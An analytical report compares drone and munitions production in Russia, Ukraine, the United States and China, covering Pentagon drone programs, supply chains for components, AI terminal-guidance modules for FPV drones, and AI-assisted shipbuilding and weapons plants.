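Russia also makes millions of small FPV drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that, according to an April 2026 statement by Ukraine's General Staff, Russia planned to make more than seven million that year, three million more than in 2025. In May, Syrskyi put the figure at 7.3 million, along with 7.8 million warheads for various drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*. These figures imply that Russia made about 4.3 million FPVs in 2025, and a doubling time of 16 months.

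This is an adversary's estimate of a plan, and there is no launch count to check it against. A rough comparison suggests that Russia uses far fewer drones. The General Staff said that Ukraine was using 1.3 strike drones for each Russian one, and Ukrainian drones of all kinds flew nearly 357,000 missions in April. At that ratio, Russian drones would have flown about 275,000 missions that month, or 3.3 million a year. Russia may have been behind its plan in April, and it may also, like Ukraine, make many FPVs that its crews never launch.

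Some Russian units adopted fiber-optic FPVs faster than the Ukrainian army did, but fiber-optic drones probably don't make up as high a share across the whole Russian army as they do in those units. Ukraine's prime minister spoke in November of "tens of thousands" of fiber-optic drones. If that was a monthly figure, even 90,000 would be only 15 percent of the roughly 600,000 FPVs a month in Russia's plan.

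Russia is also expanding its specialist drone forces to a planned 101,000 people. Russian drones do much of their damage behind the front, where they attack the roads that carry supplies and replacements. By August 2025 these attacks were helping Russian troops advance on important towns, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). The institute later judged that months of such attacks were the biggest factor in enabling the Russian advance at Pokrovsk that autumn. Fiber-optic drones are well suited to attacking roads because jammers placed along them cannot stop the drones.

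### Large plants compared with workshops

A large plant can spread its fixed costs over many drones. If the $1.7 billion deal with Iran covered the 6,000 drones in the original plan, each cost about $280,000, including a share of the training and equipment. Spread over the 60,000 armed drones planned for 2026 alone, the same sum would be about $28,000 each. Ukraine's workshops have much smaller fixed costs. An FPV costs $300 to $400 and a Geran up to $50,000, but these prices are a poor measure of which system is more efficient, because a Geran flies hundreds of kilometers farther and carries a far larger warhead.

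The other advantage of a large plant is that it builds drones to standard designs. Identical drones can share launchers, spare parts and training, whereas some Ukrainian brigades have to rework many of their FPVs. Standardization is limited even in Russia, whose August plan listed nine models.

Russia has made small changes to the Geran without stopping production. It added cameras, radio modems and antennas that resist jamming, and the share of drones that got past Ukrainian defenses rose from about 3 percent in early 2025 to 17 percent in December. Anokhin also credits shorter routes and the sheer number of drones. (The study calls these drones "hits," but its hits and interceptions always add up to total launches, which leaves no room for drones that missed.)

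Russia needed about two and a half years to go from testing jet drones to producing 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. Output fell in July 2026 while the plants switched to the new models. A Ukrainian workshop can send a modified FPV to the front within weeks, but replacing a propeller with a jet engine takes much more work than changing a radio. Ukraine has also struggled to produce jet-powered interceptors in quantity.

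Long-range drones do not have to come from one giant site. Russia's defense ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, about 2.5 times the number Owl Insight counted Russia launching at Ukraine. Owl Insight considers the ministry's data heavily manipulated, and the total may include smaller models. But even half that total would exceed Owl Insight's count of Russian launches.

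### What strikes on the plants achieved

Yelabuga is an obvious target because so much of Russia's drone production is concentrated there. The Geran-2 accounted for 88 percent of armed drones in the 2025 plan. If nearly all Geran-2s came from Yelabuga, losing the plant would have removed most of Russia's armed drone output. By comparison, losing an average leading FPV maker would reduce Ukraine's output by less than 2 percent.

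Distance and size have protected the plant so far. Ukraine said a strike in April 2025 damaged it, yet Russian launches rose from 2,422 that month to 4,003 in May and 6,297 in July. Stored drones could have made up for a short interruption in production, but there is no sign of lasting damage.

Attacking the supply chain may work better. An independent analyst concluded from satellite images that a strike on August 1, 2026 hit all three underground stores for drone warheads and fuel at a site in the Bryansk region, near Ukraine. Even so, launches of jet drones rose fivefold between August and September. Skibitskyi claims in Odessa Journal's *Vadym Skibitsky* (2026) that Ukrainian strikes have disrupted or halted production of certain weapons and chemicals, but he does not say that drones are among them.

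The threat has made Russia spend more on protection. Workers hung metal netting over the roofs of the first two buildings in mid-2023, and by September 2025 they had built an earth-covered bunker, probably for warheads. NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* reports that Russia is now building about 42,000 square meters of underground workshops, more than a third of the floor area of the four main production buildings. Russia is also still expanding above ground, where it has built five new halls, according to Zoria's *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (2026).

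### What Russia managed, and what it needed from abroad

About three years after its first delivery of Iranian drones, Russia was launching more than 5,000 drones a month, despite sanctions and a modest electronics industry. Outside analysts did not expect this growth. In September 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) calculated that Yelabuga could supply another 4,700 drones by September 2025. Russia launched about 22,700 armed drones in the first nine months of 2025, and Kupol's planned output could account for only a small part of the difference.

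The state created much of this growth by placing large orders, and it penalizes managers who miss their targets. But Russia also needed foreign technology. Iran supplied a working design and taught Russia how to build it, which saved years of development. Russia then bought the electronics it could not make. Ukrainian intelligence found 45 foreign components in the jet-powered Geran-3, including some from the United States, Germany and Japan. Sanctions made such parts more expensive and harder to get but did not cut off the supply.

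China now matters most to Russia's production of attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War believes Russia could not keep up its current pace without Chinese components, according to Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*. The jet models have deepened this dependence, because every Geran-4 and Geran-5 needs a Chinese turbojet that costs $35,000 to $40,000. At 3,000 drones a month, the engines alone would cost about $1.3 billion a year. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that these models have lost the earlier Geran's main advantage, its low price. Russia is trying to make its own turbojets, but until it succeeds, Chinese suppliers will largely determine how many of its fastest drones it can build.

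## Drone production in the United States and China

The United States makes far fewer small drones than Ukraine or Russia, but nobody has published a reliable national total. *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds significant gaps in the public data on manufacturing capacity. Most of the widely used figures are individual analysts' judgments, and some are more than two years old.

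| Figure | Date | What it describes | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000–30,000 a year | March 2024 | Capacity | Bing West, in an essay |
| "Low four-figures" a month (about 12,000–36,000 a year) | August 2024 | All American output | Bryan Clark, Hudson Institute |
| "Mid-single-digit thousands" a month (about 48,000–72,000 a year) | August 2024 | All American output | David Benowitz, DroneAnalyst |
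| About 100,000 a year | 2025 | Output in one article, capacity in another | Not named |
| 13,440 in just over five months | August 2026 | Deliveries to one Pentagon program | The program's own tracker |

The lowest estimate appears in Helwig's *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition*, which cites West's essay for the Hoover Institution. It is close to the estimate Clark gave Defense One (2024) five months later, but Clark was describing output, which weak military demand was holding down. As a measure of capacity, 20,000 to 30,000 was probably too low even in 2024, because Skydio said it alone could make 2,000 drones a month, or 24,000 a year.

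The figure of 100,000 is harder to trace. Euromaidan Press' *Three years ago Ukraine bought Turkish drones* attributes it to "some estimates" reported by Bloomberg and treats it as military output. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America should work fast and establish drone dominance* calls it capacity. Neither article identifies who made the estimate or how.

The best recent evidence is the Pentagon's online tracker for its Drone Dominance Program. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that companies had shipped 2,960 drones, and Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, counted 13,440 by August 25. The increase of about 10,500 took two to three months, which is 3,500 to 5,000 a month. At that rate, the program alone would receive 42,000 to 60,000 small attack drones a year, not counting other military orders or civilian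 sales. The estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 a year is out of date, and a national capacity of 100,000 now looks plausible.

Even 100,000 drones a year is less than the claimed monthly output of one Ukrainian manufacturer, SkyFall. Its British partner puts that figure at 123,000, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026).

### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

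The Pentagon first tried to buy cheap drones in bulk through Replicator, a program Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. The goal was to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous aircraft and boats within two years, but press reports in 2025 put deliveries in the hundreds. Price was one problem. A Hoover Institution essay, apparently about Replicator, criticized the Pentagon for putting $1 billion into "cheap drones" and then choosing an established contractor that charged more than $50,000 each. At that price, $1 billion would buy fewer than 20,000 drones.

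At a March 2026 hearing, Owen West, who now directs the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, said the U.S. military had been paying $30,000 to $40,000 for a 10-inch drone that adversaries buy for about $500 (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026)). Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, said Chinese subsidies and predatory pricing had driven American makers out of the world market and left them with too few customers to bring costs down.

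The Drone Dominance Program, launched in December 2025, is meant to create those customers. It has $1.1 billion to spend over about two years, mostly on one-way first-person-view (FPV) drones, and it announced quantities and prices in advance so that companies could plan their investments. Companies compete in four rounds, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. Military pilots fly and score the drones, and the companies with the best scores get the largest orders.

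The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan to buy about 340,000 drones in four rounds. Orders would rise from 30,000 drones in the first round to 150,000 in the last, while the number of vendors would fall from 12 to five and the price per drone from $5,000 to $2,300.

In the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning, Georgia, 25 companies flew roughly 800 missions over two weeks in February and March 2026. Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* describes one mission in which pilots flew ten kilometers to a net, under pine trees that weakened the radio signal, and another in which they had to hit a target one room deep inside a building. The pilots had about two hours of training on each model. Afterward they answered the question "Would you take this drone to battle?"

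Drones flew farther in the second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado, than in the first, in Georgia. All 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent of the drones in the first round had reached 10, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The comparison is inexact because Fort Carson lacks Georgia's dense forest and weaker designs had already dropped out. Forty-nine companies took part in the qualifying trials, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, and only 19 flew in the Gauntlet itself.

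### Orders, deliveries and prices

The program has ordered and received fewer drones than it planned. Officials say they ordered 30,000 after the first round, but the tracker showed orders for only 22,320 in late August. Companies were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months they had delivered 60 percent, and only three of the 11 companies had finished: Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon Aerospace.

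Delivered drones may also still be awaiting inspection. In June, Neros had shipped its full order of 2,400 drones, but the military had accepted only 1,040. In August, the military had not formally accepted any of the drones from Ukrainian Defense Drones, ModalAI or Skycutter, which is SkyFall's partner and had the top score in the first round.

Roblin thinks a shortage of parts that meet American rules against Chinese components likely caused the delays. That can be only part of the explanation, because the first round still allowed Chinese motors and batteries. Travis Metz, who runs the program, estimated that "the vast majority" of drones bought in an earlier phase probably had Chinese motors (Stone (2026), in *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*). A shortage of other parts, such as sensors or navigation chips, could still have delayed companies,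 as could inexperience, since many had never built drones by the thousand.

After the second round of its drone competition, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, reports orders for 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Published figures provide little evidence for officials' statements that these drones are cheaper than the first batch. The planned budget for the second round was $300 million for 60,000 drones, or $5,000 each, the same as in the first round. Neros has received roughly $100 million in orders, or about $5,400 for each of its 14,000 new drones and the 4,400 it had sold earlier, although the money may also cover controllers or spare parts.

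The targets have also slipped. *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026) already gives a goal of more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, down from the original 340,000. If the price stays near $5,000, $1.1 billion will buy 220,000 drones. Buying 340,000 for the same money would require an average price of about $3,200. Metz told senators the goal was to get below $2,000 by the end of the program, but a Pentagon article in June gave a target of about $3,000.

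In July, Metz expected total drone orders to reach just under 200,000 by February 2027. The first two rounds account for about 84,000, including a bonus order for Neros, so the third would have to add well over 100,000. Terrill reports that the third round is now due to begin in the spring, which makes the February date unlikely. Ukraine would produce 200,000 drones in about 12 days at the rate of 500,000 a month that Metz estimates.

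Senator Jeanne Shaheen objected that Ukrainian companies change their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon holds a competition every six months. Metz answered that the six-month cycle applies only to the physical drone and that companies may update its software nightly or weekly. Software updates would help with guidance and against some kinds of jamming, but a radio that works only on blocked frequencies still needs new hardware.

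The United States also plans to have fewer vendors than Ukraine, which has more than 160 FPV makers. Metz expects three or four large producers to remain eventually, so a fire or a missing part at one of them could stop a quarter or a third of national output.

### LUCAS and Merops

The United States has moved faster when it started from a weapon that already worked. LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136. CSIS gives it an 18-month "concept-to-development timeline," which may not extend to its first use in combat. The first squadron was in the Middle East by December 2025, and American forces fired LUCAS drones at Iran in the opening days of the war.

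Copying the Shahed removed much of the uncertainty from the project, because Russia and Iran had already shown that a slow, propeller-driven drone could hit distant targets if an army launched enough of them. American engineers did not have to invent a new kind of weapon. Russia had saved time in much the same way. The engineers could also accept modest performance, because a LUCAS costs $55,000, about 2 percent of the price of a JASSM.

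Production of LUCAS has been much less impressive than its development. American forces in the Middle East had received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones by early November 2026, according to a Pentagon announcement carried in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The total may include models other than LUCAS. In October, Russia launched that many Shahed-type drones, including decoys, about every six days.

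The combat value of LUCAS is also hard to judge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told senators that it had "flipped the cost curve" by making Iran use more expensive weapons to stop it. But the Pentagon has not released a full assessment, so the public does not know how many of the drones got through.

The Merops, an interceptor drone made by Perennial Autonomy, reached American forces quickly for a similar reason. The company had developed it for Ukraine, where crews used it against Russian Shahed drones, so the Army could buy a tested product that was already in production. The Army needed one urgently because of the war with Iran. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress in April 2026 that the Army had bought 13,000. At less than $10,000 each, they cost under $130 million in total.

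These numbers are much closer to what a war requires. The Pentagon said in November that more than 24,000 counter-drone systems had been sent to the Middle East during the year. It did not say how many were Merops, and the total could include jammers or other equipment. The Pentagon also gave Perennial a contract worth up to $500 million for interceptors and attack drones, which should let the company plan beyond one emergency order.

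### Chinese drone makers

China dominates the civilian drone market. According to the Hoover Institution, DJI, China's largest drone maker, has 76 percent of the world's commercial market for small drones. Wicker put China's total share of the non-military market at more than 90 percent. The figures are compatible, since DJI has Chinese competitors, but neither measures how many drones China makes.

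The available estimates of Chinese drone production are weak. DroneXL (2026), a trade website, says that China makes more than four million drones a year. Pirate Wires' *Drone Wars (We're Losing)*, an opinion piece, puts China's capacity at about 500,000 a month, or six million a year. Both figures are plausible, since China could well have been using about two thirds of its capacity, but neither publication shows how it arrived at its figure.

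Drone parts provide better evidence of how much Chinese factories can produce. Metz told senators that Ukraine built about 4.4 million small drones in 2025, and Ukrainian statements imply that Russia made about 4.3 million FPVs. At four motors each, those drones needed roughly 35 million motors. Ukrainian factories make only 14 percent of the motors for the country's FPVs. If Russia is about as dependent on imports, the two countries imported about 30 million motors, most of them probably from China. That would be enough for 7.5 million drones, more than either estimate of China's own drone production.

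China does not publish its military drone orders, and they cannot be inferred from market shares. The Chinese military could hold millions of FPV drones or relatively few. Counting DJI's output as a stockpile of weapons would be a mistake.

Judging from Ukraine's experience, China could probably switch to military drone production quickly. An FPV is simpler than a DJI camera drone, which needs a stabilized camera and elaborate flight software. Ukrainian workshops took three years to reach about three million FPVs a year while importing most of the parts. China would have the parts close at hand and far more factories and electronics workers, so it might reach the same output within a year.

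Making millions of warheads, protecting radio links against American jamming and training pilots would be harder. Small drones would also be less useful over Taiwan than in Ukraine. An FPV with a range of 20 kilometers cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, so Chinese troops would have to land first or launch the drones from ships near the coast. Metz said American FPVs would also not suit many missions in the Pacific because of the distances. China's capacity to build larger, Shahed-type drones would matter more there, and civilian quadcopter sales are a poor measure of that capacity.

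### Where a small drone's parts come from

American law bars Chinese flight controllers, radios and cameras from military drones, with few exceptions, but it does not bar Chinese motors or batteries. The Pentagon excluded those too from the second Gauntlet.

| Part | Largest source | Supply in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | China | Little production; one maker, according to Shaheen |
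| Magnets inside the motors | China | Small |
| Batteries | China | Large and growing, but mostly for cars |
| Cameras | China | Infrared cameras are hard to find in bulk |
| Flight controllers and other circuit boards | China | About 4 percent of world circuit-board production |
| Radios | China, for cheap models | American and allied models, usually more expensive |
| Optical fiber | China | Substantial production, mostly for telecommunications |

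Motors are the most obvious gap. Shaheen said ePropelled, in New Hampshire, was the only American company making them for drones. She represents the state and was asking for federal help for the company, so her claim may overlook smaller producers. But Metz agreed that ePropelled was not yet producing at scale.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense website, an entirely American motor line could be running within 12 months, given government orders and investment, at roughly $30 a motor. A set of four would cost about $120, which is affordable in a $2,000 drone but is about a quarter of the price of a $500 one.

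The magnets may be harder to replace than the motors, because they are made with rare-earth metals that China mines and refines in much larger quantities than any other country. A new motor factory in New Hampshire that imports Chinese magnets would still depend on China.

The battery capacity planned for American factories far exceeds what the Drone Dominance program would need. War on the Rocks estimates that a billion drones would need 0.25 terawatt-hours of lithium-ion cells, or 250 watt-hours each, and that American factories were due to have 0.8 terawatt-hours of annual capacity within a year. The program's original target of 340,000 drones would use about 0.01 percent of that capacity. However, FPVs need light cells that discharge very quickly, and a car-battery plant may need new equipment to make them.

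Circuit boards look more difficult, since the American share of world production has fallen from 30 percent to about 4 percent. Drone production uses few boards compared with phone and car production, so allied producers in Taiwan or South Korea could probably supply enough in peacetime. But a war over Taiwan could cut off those suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

### China's export restrictions

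China began requiring export licenses for some drones and drone parts in 2023 and later tightened the rules. In October 2024, it imposed sanctions on Skydio, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone because it had no other supplier ready. In April 2025, China extended the license requirement to several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Zoldi cites the magnet controls as evidence that China will use its position as leverage even in peacetime.

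The restrictions have affected Ukraine and Russia unequally. President Zelensky complained in 2025 that China had stopped selling Mavic camera drones to Ukraine while Russia could still get them. China denies arming either side. Ukrainian drone output still rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, so enough parts were getting through, often through intermediaries. The controls probably raised prices and caused delays more than they limited total output. A complete cutoff would be much more serious for both countries.

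The United States would have to expect to lose access to Chinese parts in a war with China, so its rules for the drone program go beyond excluding individual parts. Inspectors check each company's list of components and take drones apart to trace where the parts came from. West hopes the drones will be American or allied by late 2027. A supply-chain policy published in July 2026 sets a more demanding long-term goal of "a wholly domestic" supply chain.

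The Pentagon is also using its orders to bring Ukrainian manufacturers to the United States. All six Ukrainian companies invited to the second Gauntlet had formed or were negotiating joint ventures with American firms, because they must produce locally to win future orders. One partnership has opened a plant near Toledo, Ohio. These companies know how to build drones in bulk, but most learned to do it with Chinese parts. SkyFall and Skycutter say they redesigned their winning drone without Chinese parts.

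Drones without Chinese parts will probably remain more expensive. Wicker said American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones, and Metz does not expect American manufacturers to match Chinese prices even at scale, partly because of wages. Supply is the larger uncertainty for now. The 60,000 drones from the second round will need about 240,000 motors, none of which can come from China.

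## AI added to existing weapons and factories

AI can add to a country's military strength through better software on existing weapons, better use of existing factories, new weapon designs, and new factories. The best evidence is for software, because Ukrainian companies have been adding guidance computers to small attack drones since at least 2024. In the United States, shipyards are using AI to plan work, and two young companies, Hadrian and Anduril, are opening new kinds of weapons plants.

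### Guidance for the last stretch of flight

An FPV drone's radio link often fails close to the target, where jamming can drown it out and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. An AI guidance module lets the drone fly this last stretch without the link. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and a small onboard computer then tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone toward it. A person still finds the target and decides to attack it, as DroneXL (2026) stressed in July when describing a new drone with one of these modules.

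The best-documented module is the TFL-1, made by The Fourth Law, a company founded in Kyiv in late 2023. The module controls the drone for the last 500 meters, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). Some other systems recognize targets from farther away. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, puts the average range in combat at one kilometer, up from 300 meters.

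### From prototype to hundreds of thousands

| Date | Step | Time since founding |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | The Fourth Law starts work on drone autonomy | – |
| July 2025 | It announces mass production of the TFL-1 | about 20 months |
| September 2025 | The drone maker Vyriy starts mass production of a model with the TFL-1 built in | about 22 months |
| December 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of drones carry the company's modules or its sister company's cameras | about 3 years |

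Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that The Fourth Law spent nearly two years on the TFL-1. Engineering took up more than half of that time. Combat brigades received some modules in the months before Vyriy's production line started, according to Hubina's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

Deliveries have fallen well short of the company's early claims. In July 2025, Anisimova (2025) reported that the TFL-1's design allowed production of hundreds of thousands a month. Even 200,000 a month would have totaled more than three million by December 2026. The latest count, in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026), is "hundreds of thousands" of drones, including drones that carry only a camera from the sister company, Odd Systems. The two companies say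 they merged in December mainly because demand exceeded what they could make, so weak demand does not explain the shortfall.

Guided drones are still a minority. If The Fourth Law had made 500,000 modules and drone makers had fitted them all in 2026, the modules would be on 6 to 8 percent of the 6 to 8.5 million FPVs that Ukraine probably made that year. Other companies make guidance modules too, so the national share may be higher. That share has certainly grown since 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year.

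The software could spread this quickly because the drones already existed. More than 200 manufacturers were building airframes that could carry The Fourth Law's products, so the company did not need to design a drone or open a factory. CSIS describes other shortcuts. Developers start from open-source software for recognizing objects in images and train small models that run on cheap chips and need little data. The Ukrainian military classes guidance modules as separate components, which speeds up purchasing. Soldiers can learn to use a guided drone in 30 minutes to a day.

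A similar kit for ground robots reached combat within five months of its announcement. The Ukrainian company Tencore had announced it by mid-July 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українська Tencore випустила АІ-модуль для наземних роботизованих комплексів* (2026). On December 2, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested it during a combat mission. The development time before the announcement is unknown, and use in one mission is far from mass delivery. Still, this is fast progress in a field that Ukrainian companies had barely explored when CSIS did its interviews.

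### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS claims the largest improvement, reporting that guidance raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, gave similar figures in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Schneider, based on conversations with drone operators. The Fourth Law itself claims a smaller gain of two to four times as many successful missions. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* also reports an early test in which every launch hit its target.

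| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officials and manufacturers |
| Joshi | 15–20% for average pilots, up to 70–75% for elite ones | over 80% | Conversations with drone operators |
| The Fourth Law | – | 2–4 times as high | Company statement |
| Early TFL-1 test | – | 10 hits in 10 launches | Trial by a combat unit |

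None of these is a controlled comparison, in which the same pilots would attack similar targets with and without the module. The test is also so small that a drone that hits 74 percent of the time would score ten out of ten in about one test in 20. CSIS's figures do not quite agree with each other. A rise from 15 to 75 percent is fivefold, but its report also says that guidance makes success three to four times more likely. Some of the successes are also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces may count on a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point. Ukraine could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing separate hit rates for guided and unguided drones from its verified strike videos.

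Going by Joshi's figures, the benefit of guidance appears to depend mostly on the pilot's skill. An average pilot becomes at least four times as likely to hit the target, while an elite pilot gains only a few percentage points. This would make guidance most valuable to an army short of experienced pilots, such as Ukraine's.

Estimates of the cost also vary. The company says the TFL-1 adds about 10 percent to the price of a drone, and earlier said 10 to 20 percent, but a $100 module would add almost 30 percent to a basic $350 FPV. Scroll.media lists the Vyriy drone with the module at 18,500 hryvnias (about $450). Even at the highest of these estimates, the module lowers the cost per hit. A $350 drone that hits one time in five costs $1,750 per hit. Adding a $100 module reduces that to $1,125 if the hit rate doubles, or about $560 if it quadruples.

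Better guidance also partly substitutes for higher production. An army that doubles its hit rate can get the same number of hits with half as many drones, warheads and launches. CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. This is probably the fastest way for a country that already makes millions of drones to use better AI to destroy more targets, though a country with 20,000 drones would gain much less from the same software.

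### What slowed the modules down

Cameras are the most serious supply problem. To follow a target at night, a guidance module needs a thermal camera, which detects heat. *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) reports that Odd Systems has made hundreds of thousands of cameras and that its founder says it makes more thermal cameras than anyone outside China. But a company spokesperson told Militarnyi that its dependence on Chinese components was "critical." In October 2026 the two companies started a project to make thermal sensors in Europe and the United States. They expect the first products in 2027 and hope to quadruple European output and double American output within three years. Expanding the supply of this one sensor could therefore take longer than developing the guidance software did.

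A drone that may fly only once needs a cheap processor, so it has to run a much smaller AI model than the ones in data centers.

Target recognition has been unreliable too. CSIS found that sensors failed in harsh weather and that software had trouble following fast or camouflaged targets. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that both Ukraine and Russia had difficulty with machine vision on drones. AI has improved a lot since then, which should help most where software caused the failures. It helps less when fog hides the target or a cheap camera gives a blurred picture. The enemy also changes its decoys and camouflage, so developers have to keep collecting new images from the front and retraining their models.

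Russia has similar technology. Russian developers say their Tyuvik drones can use image recognition and preloaded maps to strike a target on their own after an operator has chosen it. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to make captured modules harder to copy, but Russian engineers can still develop their own.

### Shipyard software

In December 2025 the U.S. Navy and Palantir, a data analytics company, launched a $448 million program called ShipOS. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, promised every participating shipbuilder AI tools that optimize its work in real time. The software combines data from business systems, old databases and the yards' operations so that managers can find bottlenecks earlier, according to *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025). The Navy began with submarines, and Bloomberg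 Government's *US Navy Turns to Palantir in Push to Speed Shipbuilding* (2025) says the Navy hopes to speed up production of the Virginia and Columbia classes.

The early results concern office work. The U.S. Navy says that in trials at Electric Boat, planning a submarine schedule took under ten minutes, down from 160 hours. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which maintains submarines, material reviews that had taken weeks took less than an hour.

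Those are large reductions in the time spent on small tasks. If Electric Boat drew up a new schedule every week, ShipOS would save about 8,300 hours a year, or 0.03 percent of the labor that went into submarine construction in 2026. It can speed up construction much more only if the better schedules keep thousands of welders and electricians from waiting for parts or redoing work. The planning times do not show whether that has happened.

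There is no good evidence yet that ShipOS has sped up the delivery of any ship. The two Virginia-class submarines commissioned in early 2026 must have been nearly finished when the program started. *Anduril Dives Into Submarine Construction With New Baltimore Plant* (Altman, 2026) reports that in October the Navy was still "struggling to meet its delivery goals." The law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarizing the Navy's shipbuilding plan, mentions reduced planning time and production bottlenecks as the early results of the Navy's digital tools.

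Submarine maintenance has improved, but the timing suggests that reforms other than ShipOS account for most of the improvement. Two thirds of the fall in total delays between fiscal years 2024 and 2026 came before October 2025, more than two months before ShipOS launched. Trials of the software started earlier, so they may have contributed a little. Gossrow reports that the Navy's submarine chief credited several years of stocking spare parts, along with faster supplier approvals and simpler contracts. Every attack submarine in maintenance at Portsmouth was on or ahead of schedule in November 2026, but so was every one at Pearl Harbor. Some of those schedules had been extended after earlier delays. To isolate the software's effect, the Navy would have to compare yards that adopted it at different times.

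Missile makers are also trying to increase output at existing plants. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in December that it was working with Hadrian on an automated production cell at one of its missile sites. The cell combines computer-controlled machine tools with robots and Hadrian's software, and will make metal parts for several weapons, including the PAC-3 and THAAD interceptors. If a shortage of machined parts is limiting production, the cell could raise output without a new building, but it would do little about shortages of rocket motors and seekers.

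### Hadrian's submarine parts plant

Hadrian opened a much larger plant for submarine parts in Cherokee, Alabama, on March 20, 2026. The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) puts the investment at more than $2.4 billion, including $900 million from the Navy. Some of the Navy's money may be for other sites, because Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026) says that the Navy's contract supports engineering work at three plants.

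Hadrian wants to automate about 80 percent of the work, partly because skilled machinists are scarce. Its chief executive told reporters that the remaining work should be simple enough to teach new employees in 30 days (Breaking Defense, 2026). The plant is still expected to create up to 1,000 jobs, so automation here would reduce the need for long training more than the need for workers.

Hadrian promised the first parts by the end of 2026. American Machinist's *Hadrian Opens Alabama Sub Plant* gives 18 to 24 months as the time to full production, or between September 2027 and March 2028. No output figures are public yet, so the plant's opening shows only that Hadrian can raise money and equip a building quickly. The Army's troubled shell plant in Mesquite also reached that stage.

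### Anduril's aircraft plant

Anduril's Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio has started production with hardly any robots. The company announced the $1 billion plant in January 2025. An executive told Janes that it would make "thousands and thousands" of unmanned systems a year. Its first product is the Fury, a jet-powered combat drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Production began on March 23, 2026, and the first aircraft left the line on July 27, according to *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026).

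| Measure | Promised or planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Start of production | July 2026 | March 2026 |
| Fury output | about 50 a year at first, 150 with three shifts | 1 by the end of July 2026 |
| All products | "thousands and thousands" a year | no total published |
| Workers | 4,000 over ten years | about 30 on the Fury line in March 2026 |

Anduril's first Fury aircraft came out on time. With one shift, an aircraft spends five working days at each of the Ohio line's 22 workstations, or 22 weeks in all, but the first took 18. In June the Air Force chose the Fury for production, according to IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility*. That makes larger orders more likely, but even 150 Furies a year would leave Anduril far short of the thousands of weapons it has promised. Most of those would have to be smaller, such as the Barracuda cruise missile, which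 Anduril also plans to make in Ohio.

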